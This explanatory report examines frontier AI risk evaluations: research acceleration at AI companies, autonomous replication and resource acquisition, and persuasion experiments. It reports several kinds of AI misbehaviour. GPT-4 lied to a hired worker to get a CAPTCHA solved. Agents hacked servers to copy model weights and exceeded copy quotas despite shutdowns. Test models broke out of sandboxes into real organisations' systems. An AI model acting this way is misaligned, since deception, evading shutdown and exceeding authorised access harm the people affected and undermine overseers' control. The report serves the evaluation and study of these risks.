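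Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator of this is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that, for several months, causes improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in one fifth of the calendar time such progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks each. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

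Faster coding could hardly trigger the one-fifth test by itself. In the simple calculation, a finite improvement in coding can make research five times faster only if coding takes up more than 80% of the time. One lucky discovery wouldn't count either, because the pace must be sustained. But a lagging indicator confirms the danger only after several months of extremely fast progress. OpenAI would have to rely on the leading indicator for an early warning, and whether a model is a "superhuman research scientist" is much more open to dispute than how long progress took.

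OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, gives the model a Critical rating for cybersecurity but contains no determination on self-improvement. The cybersecurity rating can't substitute for one, because a model might break into well-protected systems without help and still be unable to plan a year of research.

Anthropic set a lower threshold than OpenAI's fivefold test. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration with two conditions. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

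In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The word "expect" in the policy allows this, and it lets a company prepare before the acceleration arrives. It also allowed Anthropic to accept the consequences of crossing the threshold without conceding the disputed claim that its existing models had already doubled the pace.

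A speed threshold doesn't measure how much of the process people still control. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on emerging security risks, discusses the difference between routine AI development and true recursive self-improvement. She asks which "configurations" call for stronger safeguards. The word draws attention to how a company has connected its systems as well as to what each model can do.

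Two companies could use the same model and progress equally fast but leave different decisions to people. In the first, agents write code for experiments that people have chosen, and people decide which changes go into the next model. In the second, agents choose the experiments, judge the results and start the next training run, while people read a weekly summary. Both companies might get the same result on Anthropic's speed test, but the second company's model would have far more opportunity to pass a flaw or a hidden goal to its successor, and people would have fewer chances to stop it. Routine development gradually becomes recursive self-improvement as people give up these decisions, so evaluators would need to examine who makes them as well as how fast the company progresses.

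### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence about acceleration at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

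METR had wide but not unrestricted access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the material it received, which also included measurements from each stage of training, Anthropic's analyses of the speedup from AI, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

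METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main calculation measured this speed in points gained per month on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
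| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration was smaller than 1.9.

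Including data on Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The data on unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. An outside forecaster with only public benchmarks could have missed much of the acceleration even with a sound analysis.

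METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it described this figure as substantially uncertain. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI help would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR thought that other factors had probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Ruling out compute, the most obvious alternative, strengthens the case for AI help.

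AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's finding, which concerned tasks with clear specifications. It is much less certain whether the models improved equally fast at work without a clear right answer.

### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, the company did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

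Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of the continuing acceleration to AI, so readers can examine the estimate of the pace more closely than the explanation for it. A doubled pace would be evidence of self-improvement only if the models helped cause it. Readers have to take the models' contribution largely on trust, which is reasonable mainly because METR had the data, took no money and published its doubts.

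METR's judgment also deserves to be taken seriously because it had objected to Anthropic's evidence before. In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was little help because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own past research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was low because of other evidence, but it objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

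By August the disagreement was over a much smaller gap. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

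Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. The published numbers alone are not enough to confirm this, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to both sides of two, and Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, which may differ from the average rate in METR's comparison. Whether the pace is still rising matters much more in practice than the difference between 1.9 and 2.1.

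If METR is right about both the pace and its cause, faster coding of the kind in the earlier example can't be the whole explanation. Cotra uses the same model to work backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast, which requires speeding up researchers by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because discoveries get harder to find. All the researchers' work, including reading and thinking, would have to speed up tenfold, as if each of them had ten days for every day that passed for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work.

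Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the speedup from internal models at about 12 times, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and METR had already explained why surveys of this kind are hard to trust. Still, faster typing alone could not produce a speedup near this size, so the models would also have to be helping researchers choose and interpret experiments.

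### TasteVal and the value of choosing well

TasteVal tests a model's judgment in AI research separately from its programming skill. End-to-end tests such as RE-Bench, a 2024 set of machine learning research tasks, measure the two together. Jaffe and Sherburn built eight tasks for TasteVal, such as selecting text to train a language model on or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI, or after 120 hours in total.

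The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

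The human baseline is the best attempt at each task. The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, so each baseline is the best of about three people, and calling it "the best of 24 experts" would overstate the comparison. Beating them is still a considerable achievement, because they had relevant research experience and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing power the models used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models became much quicker at reaching a good solution, but their best solutions did not improve as sharply.

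For self-improvement, speed is valuable in itself. If the result carried over to its own work, a company with a fixed number of chips could learn as much from its experiments in half the time. This is an important reply to people who expect computing power to limit AI research, because a model that chooses experiments well lets a company learn more from the chips it has. However, Jaffe and Sherburn measured experiments run one after another on one chip, while leading companies run many at once on thousands, so the 2.3 figure can't be applied directly to a company's research budget.

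### Why the same models fall short of Epoch AI's staff

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability.

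Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. Every TasteVal task has a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score. The model can try something, see whether the score went up and try again, and a disappointing attempt wastes only some chip time. In Epoch's research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the most important findings, and they had no score to show them which those were. They also tended to settle for their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better human work, which makes it hard for a model to correct itself.

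TasteVal contains a small test of this explanation. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the practice scores. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had also been able to see the scores, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Still, both drops are in the direction Epoch's findings would suggest.

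The two studies also use different standards. A compute multiplier measures how much sooner a certain score is reached, while Epoch asked whether the finished work was good enough to use. A model that speeds up work may still not produce results of that quality.

The studies agree more about the models' weaknesses than their headline results suggest. In TasteVal, the people with the strongest runs measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature, much as Epoch's staff found models reusing existing ideas. But the human experts' solutions had no new components either, so this doesn't clearly separate the models from people. Forty hours on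 one chip may not be enough for a new component to improve the score.

Two other tests suggest that choosing a research question is harder for models than designing a study. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's preferred choice about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model and 50% for random guessing. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

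A model could therefore do disappointing work at Epoch and still speed up the development of its successor. Much of AI development consists of improving a measurable score, so a company can discard failed attempts automatically, which it can't do with most office work. Ordinary usefulness, meaning work that a manager would accept without redoing it, may be a poor early warning of this danger.

### Whether a bottleneck will stop the loop

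Sceptics can accept all these measurements and still doubt that AI self-improvement will keep accelerating. As AI takes over the tasks it does well, the remaining tasks take up most of the time and limit how fast research can go. In the earlier calculation, making coding instant left 60% of the work untouched. If models then automated most of that too, the limit might become the days it takes to train a large model, which choosing experiments better can't entirely remove.

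Jaffe and Sherburn think that progress on their tasks came mainly from tuning and adapting known methods, not from new ideas. If those gains run out and further progress needs new methods, the trend of doubling every three months could slow. Their estimates also leave out the ability to choose problems, and would be too high if models improve more slowly at that.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the claim that research has already reached one, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers can't judge how thorough it was. The finding also covers only a year. A bottleneck that takes effect only at five times the old pace of research would not be detectable at twice the old pace, but it would determine whether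 a company ever reached OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Forecasts of AI progress are very sensitive to how fast models' research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend they measured on eight small tasks into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. The model's probability that improving taste would be enough to keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the calculation assumes that taste improves as fast at the leading companies as it does on their tasks.

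By Cotra's argument, if discoveries keep getting harder to find and the human workforce grows only at its old rate, AI has to help more each month just to hold progress at twice the earlier pace. If progress stayed at that doubled pace through 2027 without faster growth in computing power, AI's contribution would therefore still be growing. A drop back towards the old pace would be evidence for the sceptics.

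## Resource acquisition: replication tests and the ordinary work of earning and buying

An AI system that escaped human control would need computers to run on and money to pay for them. Earning money and renting computers are also routine business tasks, and companies want agents that do them well. Autonomous replication, in which a model obtains money and computers and uses them to run copies of itself without human help, therefore depends largely on skills that customers would pay for.

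### The parts of autonomous replication

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises a framework that METR proposed in 2023, in which an agent would earn money through freelance work or cybercrime, spend it on computing power, and install its own weights on new machines. A model's weights are the values of its adjustable connections, and anyone who has them can run the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures persistence, the ability to keep a copy running.

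| Part | Everyday version | What the dangerous version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Freelance programming, or running an online shop | Nobody has authorised the agent to keep or spend the money |
| Computing power | Renting a server on the company's account | The agent passes itself off as a customer, or steals the server |
| A copy of the model | Installing a published model on a new machine | The agent takes weights that the developer keeps secret |
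| Persistence | Restarting a service after a crash | The agent restarts it after its owner has tried to shut it down |

Everything in the middle column is ordinary work for a system administrator or a small-business owner. Copying the model varies most in difficulty. If the developer has published the weights, as Alibaba has for many of its Qwen models, copying them can be an ordinary download. If the developer keeps them secret, someone has to steal them, and METR's framework did not require a model to be capable of that theft.

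### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In 2023 OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the testers put the model in a loop that let it run programs, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. They gave it a little money and an account for using a language model, and tested whether it could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. It was ineffective at all three. The testers could not retrain the model for the task or try the final version, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both.

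The trial became famous for a lie GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. GPT-4 had hired the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

A fuller account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, makes the episode much less impressive as resource acquisition. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it. At one point the model planned to give the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either, and the researcher replaced that plan with a hint to go back to the worker. The bill was $28.64 before the tip. The CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the model had the answer, so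 the model never logged in.

ARC Evals had helped on purpose, to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the time. GPT-4 came up with the lie on its own, which is decent evidence that it could deceive a stranger in a sentence or two. But the episode is poor evidence that it could obtain resources, because people provided the plan, the money and a correction when it got stuck. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back at the trial, also stresses how much of the work the researchers did.

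In a later study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), testers gave four agents 12 tasks related to replication and no longer helped them, except to get around refusals. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

A year later, OpenAI's GPT-4o still failed. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials of replication tasks, such as getting an openly available model running on a cloud account, though GPT-4o completed some of the steps. The same document gives it 95% on OpenAI's coding interview for researchers, but this doesn't establish a large gap between its coding and replication abilities, because the interview score is pass@100, meaning the model had 100 tries at each question and needed only one success. A success rate of 3% per try would be enough for 95%, and a true rate of 3% on the replication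 tasks would still give no successes in 100 trials about one time in 20. GPT-4o probably succeeded on more than 3% of its tries at the interview questions, but these two figures alone don't show that.

### From separate steps to a working copy

AISI's RepliBench (2025) splits replication into 20 groups of tasks. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20. That score is lenient because it allows ten tries at each task.

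AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best on the parts closest to office work, obtaining money and computing power, which includes passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. They struggled to install themselves on the new machines and to keep their access.

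AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions because its tasks are simplified and a real attempt would require a model to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing.

Other researchers tested the copying stages together. In their 2025 self-replication study, Air and colleagues required the system to transfer its full weights and run on the target machine. They reported a 70% success rate for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, but they had given the agent access to the target in advance.

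Air and colleagues at Palisade Research removed that help in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a practice server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead.

| Model | Runs refused | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 6% | 6% |
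| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 27% |

Anyone can download and retrain the Qwen models, so refusals offer the least protection there, and 19% is a better guide than 7% to what a criminal could get from Qwen3.5-122B. Most models had only 36 to 48 runs that didn't end in refusal, so the margins of error are wide (roughly 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6), but chance can't explain a rise from 6% to 81% within nine months.

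The models often broke into a server but failed to set up a working copy of the model there. Qwen3.6-35B, another model in the study, took full control of the server in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. Qwen3.5-122B lost the most runs just after the break-in, when a second agent had to find the model's files. Companies train agents to do this kind of routine administrative work. If Qwen3.6-35B finished the installation in 80% of the runs where it had control, its overall success rate would rise from 13% to 65% without any improvement in hacking.

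The researchers also rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy attacked the third, and so on. The researchers stopped the experiment after 2 hours and 41 minutes, when there were three copies. Such a chain grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy on average. At a success rate of 33% per target, a copy with one target makes an average of 0.33 further copies, so the chain dies out, while four equally easy targets would raise the average to 1.3, enough for the chain to grow.

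Real targets would be harder than the practice servers, each of which had one simple flaw, no defences, and an expensive chip suitable for running the model. The agents also never had to earn or spend money, so the experiment didn't test whether they could.

### Running a shop

Most research on how models acquire money has looked at legitimate businesses. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, introduced Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The better models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed, for instance because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. In Anthropic's Project Vend, also begun in 2025, Claude ran a real shop in the company's office. It found suppliers and took customers' requests, but it lost money in its first month,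 partly by selling goods for less than they cost. The shop did better in a later phase with newer models and improved tools.

Those results are old for this field, but the comparison with replication doesn't depend on them. An agent that runs a shop profitably for months has shown that it can earn money and stay on task over many steps, and a replicating agent could use both abilities. But the shop's owner supplies the bank account, legal identity and premises, nobody is trying to close the shop down, and the agent has no reason to hide. Its success therefore provides almost no evidence about persistence.

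Failure at running a shop isn't very reassuring either, because an agent that can't price a can of cola might still take over a server, as Qwen3.6-27B did, without earning any money first.

If an agent did have to cover its own costs, a small improvement in ordinary earning could matter a great deal. In an invented example, each copy rents a chip for $2 an hour, or $48 a day, and needs $240 to start another copy. A copy that earns $45 a day loses $3 a day and would use up $250 of savings, the amount on GPT-4's debit card, in less than three months. A copy that earns $60 a day, a third more, saves $12 a day and can pay for a second copy after 20 days. If every copy does equally well, their number grows exponentially and reaches about a thousand after 200 days. Growth would slow as the copies competed for the same freelance jobs and cloud providers closed suspicious accounts, but someone who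 saw a benchmark score rise by a third would have little reason to expect such a large change.

### Permission as the dividing line

Since the skills overlap so much, one proposal is to separate ordinary from dangerous resource acquisition by whether the agent is authorized to do it. If a company allows an agent ten servers, the agent exceeds its authority by renting an eleventh or raising the limit to twenty, even though the command may be almost identical to the one for renting the tenth.

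Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, similarly single out replication by agents that disregard resource quotas or instructions not to spread. In one experiment, an agent managed a service on a cluster of servers while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies to save resources. The researchers recorded whether the agent made new copies, whether it moved the service somewhere safe from the shutdowns, and whether it exceeded three copies.

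Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-2.5-72B could both copy the service, but they differed greatly in how many copies they made. Gemini made new copies in every run and exceeded three in 80% of runs, but it completed the move in only 20%. Qwen made copies in 80% of runs, never exceeded three, and never completed the move.

Liu and colleagues describe the agents as responding to threats to their survival, but the agents may simply have been following the task instruction, which told them to keep their service available and take "appropriate measures". An engineer with the same instruction would add servers too. The instruction also mentioned that resources were scarce but did not specify how many copies an agent was authorized to make, so it is hard to tell carelessness from disobedience.

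Even with clear limits, checking each action separately may not be enough. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) modeled five agents that run a government's computing systems. The government has ordered a dangerous program to stop. One agent has permission to create standby copies of critical programs, and another has permission to restart them. Neither can undo the stop alone, but together they can, because the stop order doesn't cover a copy made later. Of the 31 possible groups of agents, 10 could get the program running again. Sahoo and Shenk did the analysis by hand and ran no experiment, so it shows what such permissions allow, not what real agents would do. It is still a good reason to limit the total result, such as the number of copies running anywhere, as well as each agent's actions.

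More importantly, the authority criterion classifies actions, but a capability test has to classify models. A model that never exceeds its quota could still help a thief who grants it a generous one. Under the rule Shevlane and colleagues proposed, the model's obedience counts as a safeguard and doesn't lower the assessment of its skill. The authority criterion is therefore useful for defining the propensity researchers should look for, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in roughly this way. It defines power-seeking as gaining and keeping power in ways the designers did not intend, and scores it as a motive, separately from autonomy and hacking ability.

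### Models that entered real systems

The question of propensity stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. According to Willison (2026), the model left its closed test environment to look for the answers. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations. The incidents involved six of the runs.

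In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among records its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as severe. In the worst known case, according to Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet*, software Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used what it obtained to get further into a security company's network.

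These incidents prove capability, since real companies had not weakened their systems for a test. They are harder to interpret as evidence of propensity, because the testers had asked the models to hack and had switched off the usual safeguards. In all four of its cases, Anthropic had also told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. If Claude had fully believed it was in a simulation, it would have thought it had permission. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

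AISI's own incident avoids some of this ambiguity because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. None caused real harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute's finding of "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

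Ten runs in 122 is 8%, while six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. These rates aren't directly comparable because the two counts cover different things. AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet and counted attempts that did no damage. Anthropic's total consists of runs in which Claude might have been able to get online, and its six are the runs in which Claude compromised a real system. A low count can mean that a model behaves well or that it rarely had the chance to misbehave.

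None of the models copied itself to the internet or started a business. They went past their limits to finish a task they had been given. This resembles Omohundro's chess robot more than an escape, and it weakens the objection to his argument that models trained on text may have no lasting goals. The model that targeted Hugging Face needed a goal only for the length of the test, and what it was looking for on another organisation's computers was useful for that goal.

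Huang and colleagues tried to predict this kind of conduct. They scored 13 models on motive, capability and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a low score on any one keeps the product low. The products correlated at 0.84 with how often the models pursued a harmful objective undetected in 400 simulated cases. Some of the correlation is expected, because the researchers designed the cases around the same factors they scored. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but Gemini failed more often. This difference is the more useful result, because a capability test alone would not have revealed it.

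### Why replication doesn't hold up a release

As replication scores rose, Anthropic and OpenAI gave them less weight, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category in 2025, so a high score no longer delays a release.

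Replication fell short of OpenAI's five criteria in 2025 for fairly clear reasons. A copy of a model harms nobody by doing freelance work and paying for its own servers. The severe harm would come from what the copies did next, such as a cyberattack, and OpenAI already tracks cybersecurity. Replication was also hard to measure because the tests at the time mostly covered separate, simplified steps.

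Measurement has improved since then. Palisade's experiment runs from break-in to working copy, and anyone can rerun it because Palisade published the code. The experiment also strengthens the case that the harm could be irremediable. Air and colleagues point out that people would have to disable every copy of a self-spreading agent to contain it. Yet in November 2026 replication was still not one of OpenAI's tracked categories.

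OpenAI could reply that its cybersecurity category already covers this risk, since a model able to seize well-defended servers would need strong safeguards anyway. That argument works well for replication by theft, but less well for a model that earns money lawfully and rents servers like any other customer, because such a model could be very bad at hacking and stay far below the cybersecurity threshold. AISI found in 2025 that models did best at earning money and renting servers. An end-to-end test in which an agent has to pay for its copy's server through honest work would measure this route, without needing a practice server to break into.

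## Manipulation: persuasion experiments and the dispute over counting them

An AI system that can't earn or steal what it needs might persuade people to provide it. It could convince an engineer to leave its servers running, or a stranger to open a bank account for it. But teachers, salespeople and charities also persuade people every day, and many now use language models to do it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about whether to count persuasion among the most serious risks of AI.

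### Two ways to change someone's mind

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons, so it works only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation, which includes deception, deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

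An adviser can persuade a retired couple with reasons, by showing them how much a fund's fees will cost them, or manipulate them, by falsely saying that the offer closes tonight. Either could lead the couple to move their savings, so a test that records only their decision can't distinguish manipulation from persuasion with reasons.

The advisers also need much of the same skill. A good tutor works out what a pupil believes, finds the mistake behind a wrong answer and picks an example that will correct it. A counsellor notices reluctance in a client's wording and waits before suggesting a change. A salesperson guesses which of a customer's objections is the real one. A con artist does all of this too, but hides the purpose and tries to stop the victim from thinking it over. That is mostly a difference in propensity, so a developer who trains a model to be a better tutor may also be giving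 it some of the abilities of a con artist. (Sycophancy is a different problem, since a sycophantic model adopts the user's opinion instead of changing it.)

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of trying to manipulate someone from the harm that results. The attempt wrongs the person even if it fails, because it doesn't respect their right to decide for themselves. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The result also matters more when assessing extreme risk, because a chatbot whose appeals to guilt convince nobody is behaving badly but is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

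### What made models more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of persuasive skill itself. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

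The versions of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues took openly available models of very different sizes and gave them all the same post-training, the stage that turns a text-trained model into a chatbot. They tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories, make moral appeals or give many facts.

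| Change | Effect on opinion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training, same post-training | +1.8 | Larger models were more accurate |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3, which could be chance | Accurate claims up 4.9 percentage points |
| Picking the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 | Accurate claims down 2.2 percentage points |
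| Instructions to give facts, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 | Lower, for example 62% accurate for the newer GPT-4o, against 78% with other instructions |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with that of August 2024 | +3.5 | Accurate claims down 12.5 percentage points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the figure in the last row mostly reflects OpenAI's post-training. That figure is larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from training a model with a hundred times more computing power than the leading models of the time. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added only 0.4 points on average.

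The number of factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between the study's conditions. The researchers checked 466,769 of these claims, mostly with another language model, and found 81% accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of changes they could identify would move opinion by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate.

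False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to produce many supporting facts probably runs out of good ones and starts using false ones. Such a model misinforms people, but it doesn't necessarily meet the definition of manipulation, which requires a deliberate attempt to bypass their reasoning.

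### Raising persuasiveness separately from general ability

These results are mixed on statistical independence. Larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones with the same post-training, much as more capable models knew more about dangerous biology in 2024. But size predicted persuasiveness poorly among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, where the estimated gain from ten times more computing power was 0.3 points (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9). A regulator would therefore learn little about which leading model was most persuasive by ranking them by size.

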